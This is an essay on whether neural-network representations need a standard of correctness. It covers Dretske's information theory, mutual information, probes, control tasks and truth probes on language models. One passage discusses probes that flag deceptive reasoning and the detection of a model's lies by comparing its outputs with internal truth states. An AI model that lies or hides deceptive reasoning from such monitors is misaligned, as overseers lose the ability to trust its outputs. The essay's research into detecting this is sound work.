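# Does representation in neural networks require a standard of correctness?

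## What is being asked when we ask what a network represents

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by running long lists of numbers through many stages of arithmetic. Engineers choose the stages and the training procedure, but training sets the details of the arithmetic, and nobody writes down what the numbers in the middle stand for. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work this out after training, and they often say that a network "represents" a word's part of speech, the position of the pieces on a game board, or whether a sentence is true.

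Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what it means for an internal state to represent something. They have mostly been concerned with brains, and much of their argument is about error. Some hold that a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, while others hold that it represents something only if there is a standard by which it could be wrong. These views can lead researchers to interpret the same neural network experiment differently.

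### A mistake about "waltzes"

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* introduces the problem with an invented case about BERT, a 2018 language model first trained on a large body of text to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one sentence followed another. Suppose engineers attach a small classifier to BERT and train the two together to sort English sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical. Suppose the resulting model wrongly labels "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher proposes that the model made this error because it treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb.

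Nobody observed this error, and Harding does not claim that the proposed reason would be the right one; she expects the real cause of any such failure to be much messier. She is interested in the proposal because it could be true or false. For it to be either, something inside the model has to be about the part of speech of "waltzes" and be capable of being wrong about it. A number on its own is neither correct nor incorrect, so without the capacity for error, "took for a verb" would add nothing to the description of how the numbers inside the model led by arithmetic to the output "ungrammatical".

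The error in the output is easier to make sense of, because the task comes with an answer key. The sentences belong to the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability, a set of 10,657 examples that Warstadt, Singh and Bowman collected from linguistics publications and described in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). Wherever possible, the labels are the judgements of the linguists who published the examples. When five doctoral students in linguistics judged 200 of the sentences, their majority verdict contradicted 13% of the labels. Warstadt and colleagues attribute a few of these disagreements to scanning errors and the rest to missing context or differences of dialect. Still, each sentence has an official label that anyone can look up.

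No such key exists for the inside of the model. The labels apply to whole sentences, and none of them gives the part of speech of a single word. We can use a grammar book to check that "waltzes" is a noun in that sentence, but not to establish that a list of numbers halfway through BERT was supposed to keep track of nouns and verbs. The philosophers disagree about this notion of what the numbers are supposed to do.

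### Two uses of "representation"

In machine learning, "representation" often means any set of numbers that a network computes between input and output. BERT trivially has a representation of "waltzes" in this sense, as it does of every other word it processes. Philosophers of cognitive science mean something narrower, an internal state that stands for something and explains the system's behaviour by doing so. A representation in this sense supports claims of the form "if the system had not represented part of speech, it would have failed the task". The proposal about "waltzes" is a claim of this kind. It does not imply that BERT has beliefs or any awareness of grammar, since Harding discusses only components of a system and what they stand for.

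The two uses are probably connected. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, presume that people call activations "representations" because they assume that activations represent in the narrower, explanatory sense. That assumption may well be right, but the loose usage makes it easy to leave unchecked. The dispute about error concerns only the explanatory sense, and the word "activation" is adequate for the loose one.

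### Vehicle and content

BERT is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies ChatGPT and Claude. It splits a text into words or pieces of words and assigns each of them a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the lists. Each layer moves information between positions in the text, processes each position separately, and adds the results to the existing lists. The list at one layer and one position, for one input, is an activation vector. So after each layer there is an activation vector at the position of "waltzes", and the layers above compute only from that vector and the vectors at other positions.

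The vector is a candidate for what philosophers call a vehicle, a physical or numerical state that carries content. Its content, if it has any, is what it represents, here perhaps that this word is a verb. Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, illustrates the difference with an adding machine. Two of the machine's physical states together cause a third. One mapping pairs the physical states with numerals and another pairs the numerals with numbers, so that when the machine is in the states paired with 2 and 3, it moves into the state paired with 5. Only the physical states cause this change; the numbers play no causal role.

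Egan also ties content to accuracy. She holds that a state has content if and only if it represents things as being a certain way, and that this gives it a correctness condition, which is what would have to be true for the representation to be correct. If she is right, anyone who ascribes content to a vector must explain when the vector would be wrong.

Harding adds that the natural vehicle in a network is the whole pattern of activation vectors across many inputs, because a single vector is informative only in relation to the others, much as a single flag signal is useless to a sailor who does not know the code.

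Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" in a way that blurs the distinction between vehicle and content. As Williams and colleagues point out, it sometimes refers to a part of the network, such as a neuron or a direction in the space of possible activation vectors, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who reports finding "the Golden Gate Bridge feature" has found a vehicle, and the name is a hypothesis about its content.

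### How researchers look inside

Evidence about vehicles and contents comes largely from three techniques. One is the probe, a separate and usually very simple classifier. Researchers train it on activation vectors paired with the correct labels (such as noun or verb), then test whether it predicts the labels for inputs it was not trained on.

In an intervention, the researcher changes an activation vector, lets the remaining layers run and compares the new output with the old one. With "waltzes", this could mean shifting the vector towards values typical of nouns to see whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

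Feature attribution divides responsibility for an output among parts of the input or among internal features. A saliency map, for example, estimates how sensitive an image classifier's output is to each pixel. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), says that these methods indicate which parts of an input matter but not necessarily how the network processes them.

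### What could give a state its content

On the simplest information account, an internal state represents a property of the world if it depends statistically on that property and the dependence is not a coincidence. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the least restrictive idea of representation in current use. By this definition, a person's heart rate represents how excited or anxious they are, and the vectors inside BERT represent part of speech if they vary reliably with it.

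Covariation is attractive mainly because it can be measured. A researcher needs only a set of inputs and a record of the internal states they produced, and does not have to decide what anything is for. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the bare covariation notion gives no principle for identifying misrepresentation and does not assign each state a single content. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one covaries with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of surface texture, so it plausibly represents all three. They think this notion suits some research projects and more demanding notions suit others. Philosophers who defend information accounts usually add conditions to allow for error.

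On a normativist account, a state represents only if something settles when it is correct and when it is wrong. This standard of correctness might come from a function, a task or somebody's purpose. The best-known versions appeal to functions. As Egan puts it, an internal state means *cat* if and only if it has the natural function of indicating cats. If a large rat sets off the state on a dark night, the bare information account seems to imply that the state meant "cat or large rat in the dark" all along, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. The function theorist can say that the state was wrong, because its job was still to indicate cats, just as a stopped heart's job is still to pump blood. But the function theorist then has to explain where the job came from. That is hard to do for animals, and it looks at least as hard for an internal vector in a network whose trainers only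 ever graded outputs.

Egan takes neither side. She is a realist about vehicles, but she treats content as a gloss, a useful description that the investigator applies to a mechanism to explain some ability. Her example is the frog that shoots out its tongue at passing flies. Philosophers have variously held that the state that triggers the tongue means *fly*, *frog food* or *small dark moving thing*. Egan thinks the answer depends on the explanatory project. *Fly* suits someone who studies the frog's place in its environment, and *small dark moving thing* suits someone who studies how its eyes and brain work. The choice is limited by what the state tracks, since a state can be interpreted as standing for share prices only if it actually follows the market. But the facts about tracking are compatible with several contents, and the investigator's purposes determine which to use. In her Brains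 Blog precis of a later book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan adds that the same kind of state might have had a different content, or none.

Egan writes about minds and brains. If her view were applied to BERT, "it took 'waltzes' for a verb" would be a convenient summary, or gloss, of a long calculation. Error would still be possible because the gloss has a correctness condition, but the investigator would supply that condition. On a generous definition, this makes Egan a kind of normativist too, one who looks for the standard outside the system.

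### Whether, what, and how to tell

Much confusion comes from conflating questions that need separate answers. One is whether a given state represents anything at all. Harding finds it plausible that current language models have internal representations of linguistic properties, but she leaves open that they do not. If they do not, the true explanations of BERT's behaviour would mention either vector arithmetic or patterns of input and output, with no intermediate level of explanation in terms of nouns and verbs.

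Suppose that the vector at "waltzes" does represent something. Whether it is wrong then depends on what it represents. "Waltzes" is a noun in John's sentence but a verb in "she waltzes". The vector's numbers could be the same whether it represents that this word *is* a verb or that this word *can serve as* a verb. In the first case, the vector is wrong. In the second, it is right, and the mistake happened later, wherever the network treated a possible verb as an actual one.

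Another question is how anyone could find out what a network represents. This question is about evidence, so an answer to it need not define representation. Covariation, for example, might be excellent evidence of representation without being what representation consists in. Harding's project mostly addresses this question. She takes three conditions that many philosophers accept (the state carries information about a property, the system uses that information, and the state could in principle misrepresent the property) and tries to turn each into a test, without claiming that together they define representation.

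### Wrong label or wrong network

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue about interpretability, considers an image model with an activation vector that goes with horses. When the model is given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the horse vector becomes active and the model uses it to clean up the picture. The researcher may have mislabelled the vector, which might really stand for "horse or cow at night", or for several unrelated things. Or the label may be right and the network has made a mistake. A record of when the vector becomes active, however long, fits both explanations.

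A commenter on the dialogue proposes looking at the predictions that follow from the activation. If it leads to a confident prediction that a flashlight would reveal a horse, and the flashlight reveals a cow, something was objectively wrong. If the prediction is evenly split between brown fur and black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" may be an accurate description of the state. This test is sensible, but it still relies on a standard of correctness because it judges the state by the predictions it produces.

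A researcher who blames the label for a misfire only rewrites the label, while one who blames the network keeps the label and repairs the network, perhaps by training it on more pictures taken after dark. A researcher who widened the label after every misfire would never count the detector as wrong, and so would leave the network's faults undiagnosed.

The same choice affects safety work on language models. Barez and colleagues note that when a probe flags deceptive reasoning, researchers still need targeted interventions to learn whether the flag is a false alarm. Other researchers hope to catch lies by comparing a model's output with an internal state that marks statements as true or false. If the model outputs a falsehood that the internal state marks as false, the output may be a lie, although Williams and colleagues warn that jokes, fiction and role play also fit this pattern. If the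 internal state marks the falsehood as true, the model is mistaken rather than lying, but only someone who accepts that an internal state can be false can draw that conclusion.

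## Carrying information about something

On the simplest information account, a state represents whatever it statistically depends on. But "depends" can be defined precisely in more than one way, and a state can carry a lot of information under one definition and none under another.

Suppose that 40% of the pictures an image network receives show horses, 10% show cows at night, and 50% show something else. One unit in the network, a single number, counts as "firing" when it passes some threshold. It fires on 90% of the horses, 80% of the cows at night, and 2% of everything else. In 1,000 typical pictures, these invented figures give the following counts.

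| Kind of picture | Pictures | Unit fires | Unit stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Cow at night | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Anything else | 500 | 10 | 490 |
| All | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |

The unit is a decent but imperfect horse detector. Does its firing carry the information that the picture shows a horse?

### Dretske's definition

By the best-known philosophical definition, it does not. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises the theory that he had set out in a 1981 book. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

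P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

The letter k stands for whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. Suppose a chess player learns that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square. If she already knows that it must be on either that square or one other, she gets the information that it is on the other. Someone without her knowledge does not get this information from the same signal.

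In the horse network, the probability of a horse given that the unit fires is 360/450, or 0.8. Because this is less than 1, the firing does not carry the information that there is a horse. Background knowledge can raise the probability. For someone who already knew that the picture was not a cow at night, it would be 360/370, or about 0.97, which is still less than 1. Neither firing nor silence completely rules out any of the three kinds of picture, so by Dretske's definition the unit on its own carries no information about which kind the network received.

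Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a picture shows a horse (0.91) and the information that it was taken outdoors (0.91), but not the information that it shows a horse outdoors, because the joint probability might be below 0.9. Second, a lower threshold would conflict with what he calls the xerox principle, which says that if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. With two links of 0.91 each, the probability from end to end could be about 0.83, so C would not carry the information that A even though each link met the threshold. Third, he wanted information to be good enough for knowledge. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, we do not know that it is red, so Dretske sees no reason to say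 we have the information that it is.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, objects that this makes the definition inapplicable to real measurement. In any complicated experiment, a Geiger counter misses some particles and gives some false alarms, yet it would be absurd to conclude that the experiment conveyed no information. Suppes accepts the mathematical consequences that trouble Dretske. He thinks that we should be more doubtful of a conclusion that depends on several uncertain premises, and that information does decay as it passes from one person to another.

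Dretske answers the worry that the probability never reaches 1 by holding some conditions fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken or snap, but engineers treat a sound spring as one of these fixed "channel conditions" and measure how the pointer covaries with the voltage against that background. He admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is somewhat arbitrary or pragmatic. His reply works fairly well for voltmeters but less well for the horse unit, because cows at night are a regular part of the network's input, and a researcher who excluded them by stipulation would be excluding the cases that most need explaining.

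Under the strict definition, information in Dretske's sense cannot be false, which matters for the dispute about error. If a signal can occur when s is not F, the probability that s is F given the signal is less than 1, so the signal does not carry the information that s is F. Dretske compares false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. If representing a horse were the same as carrying the information that a horse is there, no state could represent a horse that was not there. Dretske did not equate the two. He thought that beliefs could be false, and he derived their content from the information-carrying role that a structure acquires through learning.

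### Raising the probability

Correlational information is a weaker notion. In its usual form, it requires only that the signal make something more likely than it was before:

P(s is F | r) > P(s is F).

Looser versions also count signals that make it less likely. The unit passes either test, since its firing raises the probability of a horse from 0.4 to 0.8.

The unit still carries correlational information about horses when the picture shows a cow at night. Its firing has the same statistical relation to horses, but anyone who inferred that the picture showed a horse would be wrong, so correlational information can mislead. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that Dretske's notion of information would rule out misrepresentation if representing were just carrying information, whereas weaker notions might allow a more direct link between information and representation.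 Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, say it is obvious that misrepresentation is possible if the content of a belief is whatever the belief is positively correlated with.

Error is possible under the bare definition, but the definition doesn't determine when the horse unit is in error. The unit's firing also raises the probability of a cow at night, from 0.1 to about 0.18 (80/450), so the definition allows its content to be either "horse" or "cow at night". When the unit fires at a cow at night, it is wrong if its content is "horse" and right if its content is "cow at night". Theorists can add a rule that only the strongest correlation counts, but then the rule, rather than the definition, determines the content.

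A raised probability may also not be a mistake. Given only that the unit has fired, 0.8 is the correct probability of a horse, even when the picture shows a cow. The mistake seems to occur when a person or a later part of the network goes from "probably a horse" to "a horse".

### Mutual information

Neither definition measures how much information one thing carries about another. Researchers measure this with mutual information, which comes from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. The theory measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and a throw of a fair die has about 2.6. The formula for uncertainty, or entropy, is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each.

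Harding applies this to networks. Let Z be the property of interest and h the activation vector, with both varying from input to input. The mutual information between them is

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h),

the uncertainty about the property beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains once we know the vector. For the horse example, h is just whether the unit fires, and Z is whether the picture shows a horse.

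1. Before anyone looks at the unit, the probability of a horse is 0.4. The uncertainty H(Z) is −(0.4 × log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 × log₂ 0.6), or about 0.971 bits.
2. When the unit fires, the probability of a horse is 0.8, and the same formula gives about 0.722 bits.
3. When the unit is silent, the probability of a horse is 40/550, or about 0.073. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.376 bits.
4. The unit fires 45% of the time and is silent 55% of the time, so the average remaining uncertainty H(Z|h) is 0.45 × 0.722 + 0.55 × 0.376, or about 0.532 bits.
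5. The mutual information is 0.971 − 0.532, or about 0.44 bits.

So learning whether the unit fired removes a little under half of the uncertainty about whether there is a horse.

The result is an amount of information, which doesn't specify any content. In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, which introduces Shannon's theory, Weaver warns against confusing information with meaning, since a message full of meaning and one of pure nonsense can carry the same amount of information. Dretske similarly points out that we can average how much information two messages carry, but we can't average the messages themselves, such as that his grandmother had a stroke and that his daughter is getting married.

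### The case for the information account

Mutual information leaves out content, but one reason to base an account of representation on it, or on covariation more generally, is that covariation can be measured. Researchers can therefore compare networks without first settling what "really" counts as a representation. Baker and colleagues give the example of the information bottleneck principle, which holds that the best internal state for a task keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the task and discards the rest. On the information account, a state that falls short of this ideal is still a representation, but a worse one, and researchers can study how much worse.

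Information is harder to measure in real networks than in a single on-off unit. An activation vector can contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the network usually computes it from the input with no randomness. Some researchers sort the numbers into bins and count how often each bin occurs. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) cautions that in such networks these estimates may track how tightly the activations cluster together instead of how much information the network has lost. Researchers can use a probe to get a rough estimate of the information about one labelled property. The quantity is still well defined even though it is hard to estimate.

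Another attraction of covariation is that it does not depend on anyone's history or purposes. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, observes that tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system being involved. Dretske thought this independence was essential because he wanted to explain why people can interpret things and television sets cannot, and an account of information that began with interpreters would have assumed what it was supposed to explain. In the horse network, the amount of information can be calculated from the counts in the table alone, so a copy of the network assembled by accident, with no training, would have the same 0.44 bits on the same pictures.

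Finally, the definition applies to brains and networks in the same way. If a neuroscientist finds cells whose activity depends on what an animal is looking at, and an engineer finds units whose activity depends on what is in a picture, they have found the same kind of relation. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that if mental representation is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

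I think this is a strong case for measuring information, but it gives less support to the claim that carrying information is all there is to representation. Wu also distinguishes the two, and holds that a system can have high mutual information with something in its environment even if none of its states represent that thing.

The amount of information a unit carries is not entirely independent of purposes, because somebody has to choose the inputs. If the researcher swaps the proportions, so that horses make up 10% of the pictures and cows at night 40%, the unit's information about horses falls from 0.44 bits to about 0.08, even though the network hasn't changed. Neither figure is a mistake, but both depend on the mix of pictures as well as on the unit.

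### Swapping firing and silence

Suppose an engineer reverses the unit, so that it fires exactly when it used to be silent. It now fires on 10% of the horses, 20% of the cows at night and 98% of everything else. Anyone who knows about the reversal can recover the old readings perfectly, so the mutual information is still 0.44 bits. The *Lecture notes* explain that any reversible rewriting of a whole layer's numbers also leaves the layer's mutual information with other variables unchanged.

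Mutual information therefore does not determine whether firing or silence means "horse". If the engineer leaves the rest of the network unchanged, the later layers will mistake most horses for something else and most other pictures for horses, even though the unit carries exactly as much information as before.

Baker and colleagues describe a human version of this. Someone puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes and, at least at first, reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the wearer's visual system has misrepresented the object's location. The amount of information in the wearer's internal states gives no grounds for saying this, because those states depend on the scene just as strongly as those of someone without the glasses.

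Correlational information does better with the reversed unit, because silence now raises the probability of a horse and firing lowers it. But it does not help much with the glasses. The state that used to occur with objects on the left now occurs with objects on the right. If we read its content from the current correlation, the state means "on the right" and is correct, but that doesn't explain why the wearer reaches left. The reason seems to be that the rest of the brain still uses the state as it did before, which we cannot infer from the correlation between the state and the scene.

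### Both directions, and many things at once

Mutual information is also symmetric. In the example, the uncertainty about whether the unit will fire is about 0.993 bits, and learning whether the picture shows a horse reduces it to about 0.554, a difference of 0.44 bits again. If that is enough for the unit to represent the horse, then the horse also represents the unit. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that, on the bare covariation notion, causes represent their effects as well as the other way round. Raising probability is symmetric too, but Dretske's relation is not. A fingerprint may guarantee that a certain person touched the gun, but touching the gun does not guarantee a fingerprint.

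But none of the definitions limits a state to carrying information about one thing. The horse unit carries roughly 0.04 bits about whether the picture shows a cow at night, as well as its 0.44 bits about horses. Dretske acknowledges that a signal's informational content is not unique. A signal that carries the information that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. If a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries that information too.

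He does exclude coincidences. His thermometer carries information about the temperature of his own room but not of yours, even when the two rooms are equally warm, because the reading depends only on his room. Similarly, if every sphere in some region merely happens to be plastic, a brain state can carry the information that an object is spherical without carrying the information that it is plastic. A researcher cannot draw this distinction from mutual information calculated on a set of pictures alone. If every sphere in the pictures is plastic and nothing else is, the two properties get the same score, so the researcher needs some further reason to think that one dependence would continue in new cases and the other would not.

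### The information in a single activation

The 0.44 bits describe the unit's behaviour over many pictures. Harding holds that a single vector is informative only as part of such a pattern, because a fixed vector does not vary with anything. Dretske insists that only individual signals have content. The two positions are compatible, since the probabilities in Dretske's definition also come from the range of cases in which the signal could occur.

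To measure the information in a single vector, Harding uses a decoder, such as a probe, that turns vectors into probabilities for each label. She defines the amount of information in the vector, relative to that decoder, as the negative of the uncertainty in the decoder's answer. With two labels, this runs from −1 bit, when the decoder gives both labels equal probability, to 0, when it is certain. A decoder that used the frequencies in the table would give −0.72 for a firing and −0.38 for a silence, so the silence is more informative. A more confident decoder that assigned "horse" a probability of 0.95 after every firing would give about −0.29 for the same firing.

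Harding notes that the amount of information does not depend on whether the decoder is right. The table's decoder gives a firing −0.72 whether the picture shows a horse or a cow. If a decoder were certain that "waltzes" in John's sentence was a verb, the vector at that word would carry the maximum information about part of speech relative to that decoder, even though the word is a noun.

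## What a successful probe establishes

The horse unit has only two states, so researchers can calculate how much information it carries from a table of counts. BERT's activation vectors hardly ever repeat exactly, so researchers can't make such a table for them and train a probe instead.

### Training, testing and the information bound

Suppose a researcher wants to probe BERT for part of speech. They run thousands of sentences through BERT, record the activation vector at every word in one layer, and pair each vector with the tag that a linguist gave the word. BERT does not change from here on. The probe takes a vector and returns a probability for each tag. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has one weight per tag for every number in the vector. For each tag, it multiplies the numbers by that tag's weights and adds up the results. It then converts the totals into probabilities.

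Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For a single word, this is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct tag. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 0.5 gives one bit and 0.05 gives about 4.3 bits, so confident mistakes add a lot to the loss. The researcher then measures the average loss on inputs that weren't used in training. Harding calls a probe successful if this average is below some threshold. She also takes success on unseen inputs as a sign that the correlation is not a coincidence.

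The loss also gives a figure in bits. For any probe,

average loss = H(Z|h) + average KL(p‖q),

where p stands for the true probabilities of the labels given the vector and q for the probe's. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The average loss therefore can't be lower than H(Z|h), the uncertainty that remains once we know the vector. Since mutual information is H(Z) − H(Z|h), it follows that

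I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − average loss.

For the horse unit, the best possible probe assigns "horse" a probability of 0.8 after a firing and 0.073 after a silence. Its average loss is 0.532 bits, and subtracting this from 0.971 gives the full 0.44 bits. An overconfident probe that assigns 0.95 after every firing has an average loss of about 0.62 bits, so it guarantees only 0.35. That is a correct lower bound, but a loose one. (With a finite test set, even the bound is an estimate.)

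A probe that succeeds shows that information is present, but failure is only weak evidence that it is absent. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) compares probing to a scavenger hunt. If a child can follow the clues, an adult surely can, but an adult might succeed where the child fails.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) concludes from the bound that the best probe for estimating mutual information is the one with the lowest loss, however complicated it is. The usual advice had been to use small, simple probes, because researchers worried that a powerful one might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what was in the network. But Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between learning the task from the vectors and finding the information in them.

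### The input already had the information

The same paper raised a more serious difficulty. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing can lose information but can't add any. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so the vectors can't hold more information about part of speech than the sentence does.

On this measure, BERT's middle layers also hold no less information than the raw text, so the two hold the same amount. This rests on the mild assumption that no two words in context ever receive exactly the same vector. If so, the vector at "waltzes" identifies one sentence and one position in it, and someone with unlimited computing power could recover John and the room from that vector alone. The assumption doesn't require training, since Pimentel and colleagues note that vectors drawn at random would almost certainly all differ as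 well.

This is awkward for anyone who thinks that a state represents whatever it has high mutual information with. On that view, the string of letters "John danced waltzes across the room" would represent the part of speech of "waltzes" at least as well as anything inside BERT. But probes score differently on different layers, so they must be measuring something that varies from layer to layer. The natural candidate is accessibility, or how easily a limited decoder can extract the information.

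Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much BERT's use of context helped. They estimated the information about part of speech in BERT's vectors and in a control that gave each word the same vector in every sentence. The estimate for BERT was higher in only five of eleven languages. In theory the control can't contain more of this information than BERT's vectors, but the estimates can be wrong because they come from imperfect probes. Most words are not very ambiguous, so a probe can do well on part of speech by recognising the word. "Waltzes" is one of the exceptions, and a probe's average score over a corpus is weak evidence of how well it handles them.

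### Three measures of accessibility

Hewitt and Liang (2019) had already proposed a check on powerful probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They worked with ELMo, a language model of BERT's generation, and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, then trained probes to predict these tags. Grammatical patterns don't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random tags.

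| Probe, on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the neural network probe could have scored nearly as well on arbitrary ones. Selectivity can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than one on the first layer but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, and leave open which layer better represents parts of speech.

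That suggestion points to a weakness in the method. The random tags depend on word identity, which the vectors encode, so a high control score may reflect the vectors as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), for example, a prompt-based probing method reached 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests had suggested otherwise.

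Researchers still use control tasks, and some now design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes had to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another computation. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes beat it. According to Barez and colleagues, high selectivity indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. That seems too strong, because a control task can rule out the shortcut it was built around, but a probe can still pass it easily by tracking another property that usually accompanies the target.

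In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) directly measured how hard it is to extract labels from vectors. Suppose Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to compress the labels, but the bits needed to get the probe to Bob count too. The whole message is short if the labels follow from the vectors by a simple rule, but long if the probe has to memorise thousands of arbitrary pairings, even if its final accuracy is high. The message's length therefore reflects both the probe's accuracy and the effort needed to achieve it.

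A more general approach came from Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is an encrypted message about an army's plans. It has high mutual information with the plans, but an enemy who can't break the code learns nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a class V of permitted decoders:

I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h).

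H_V(Z) is the lowest average loss that any decoder in V can achieve without seeing the vector h, and H_V(Z|h) is the lowest it can achieve when it sees h. Their difference is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, and the information that a linear probe can use if V contains only linear probes.

This definition is not bound by the data-processing inequality, since decrypting a message increases the information a limited reader can get from it. BERT's layers could likewise increase the information such a reader can get about part of speech. The definition is also directional, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, whereas plain mutual information is symmetric.

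The drawback is that the answer now depends on the decoder. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative". When we want to explain the network's behaviour, the relevant decoder is the rest of the network, and nobody knows in advance which probes resemble it. Harding treats probes as stand-ins for the later layers and suggests preferring linear probes, and the smallest that work, but she considers the full list of suitable stand-ins an open problem. Yetman argues that a deep network could learn to extract whatever a small linear probe can. This seems right, but it shows only that the later layers could have learned to use the information, not that they did.

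### Probes on untrained networks

If a vector holds whatever information its input held, a probe should also succeed on an untrained network, and it does. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" to social emotions because they did not correct for making many comparisons at once.

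Méloux and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of BERT to predict whether a film review was positive or negative, using 1,000 sentences and averaging the vectors across each sentence. Then they gave BERT random weights and trained new probes, repeating this 100 times. Every layer of the trained BERT did well compared with random guessing, but none did significantly better than the 100 random networks, although the later layers were starting to do better. When the probes predicted part of speech instead, on 500 sentences, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

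Part of the explanation is that each word enters the network with its own vector, and random arithmetic doesn't destroy the differences between words. A third experiment separated the contribution of the word vectors from that of the layers above them. Probes had to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and scrambled only the layers above. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The scrambled layers lowered that figure to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. So the trained layers contributed something, but far less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

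Méloux and colleagues warn against reading the results as proof that the other layers lack information about part of speech. Those layers contain the information, and much of it is easy to extract. Méloux and colleagues think the mistake is in what researchers claim based on the score, for example when they cite a probe's success as evidence that the network computes the property.

A defender of the bare information account could accept all of this and say that scrambled networks also represent sentiment, only less well than trained ones. The experiments don't refute that view, but it gives up the sense of "representation" that helps explain a network's success. A scrambled BERT can't classify reviews or do anything else of interest, so its "representation" of sentiment has no success to explain.

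### Truth probes and the word "not"

Several research groups have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, partly in the hope of building lie detectors. Yetman discusses a 2024 experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the language model LLaMA 30B, using six sets of labelled statements. The probes classified these statements with accuracies between 72.2% and 97.3%. The same probes were much less accurate on negated versions of the statements, and some did worse than chance.

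Scores below chance are informative, because a probe that had found nothing relevant in the negated statements would get about half of them right. A probe could do worse if, for example, it had learned to detect whether a city and a country go together.

| Statement | True? | City and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | Yes | Yes |
| Rome is the capital of France | No | No |
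| Paris is not the capital of France | No | Yes |
| Rome is not the capital of France | Yes | No |

On statements without "not", matching and truth always coincide, so testing the probe on new statements of that kind would not separate them. The probe is wrong on every negated statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that their probes had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not in general. Chalmers (2025) makes a related point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

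Yetman replies that we still learned something from the probes, because a state that covaries most directly with a substitute for truth also indirectly reduces uncertainty about truth. He compares this to the visual cortex, where cells respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain processes their firing as information about objects.

By the correlational definition he is right, but how much information the matching state carries about truth depends on the mix of statements. If the four statements in the table are equally common, learning that city and country match leaves the probability of truth at one half, so the matching state carries no information about truth. With only the first two, it carries a full bit. The cortex example also relies on more than correlation. The firing counts as being about objects because the brain processes it that way, and a probe can't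 establish the corresponding fact about LLaMA.

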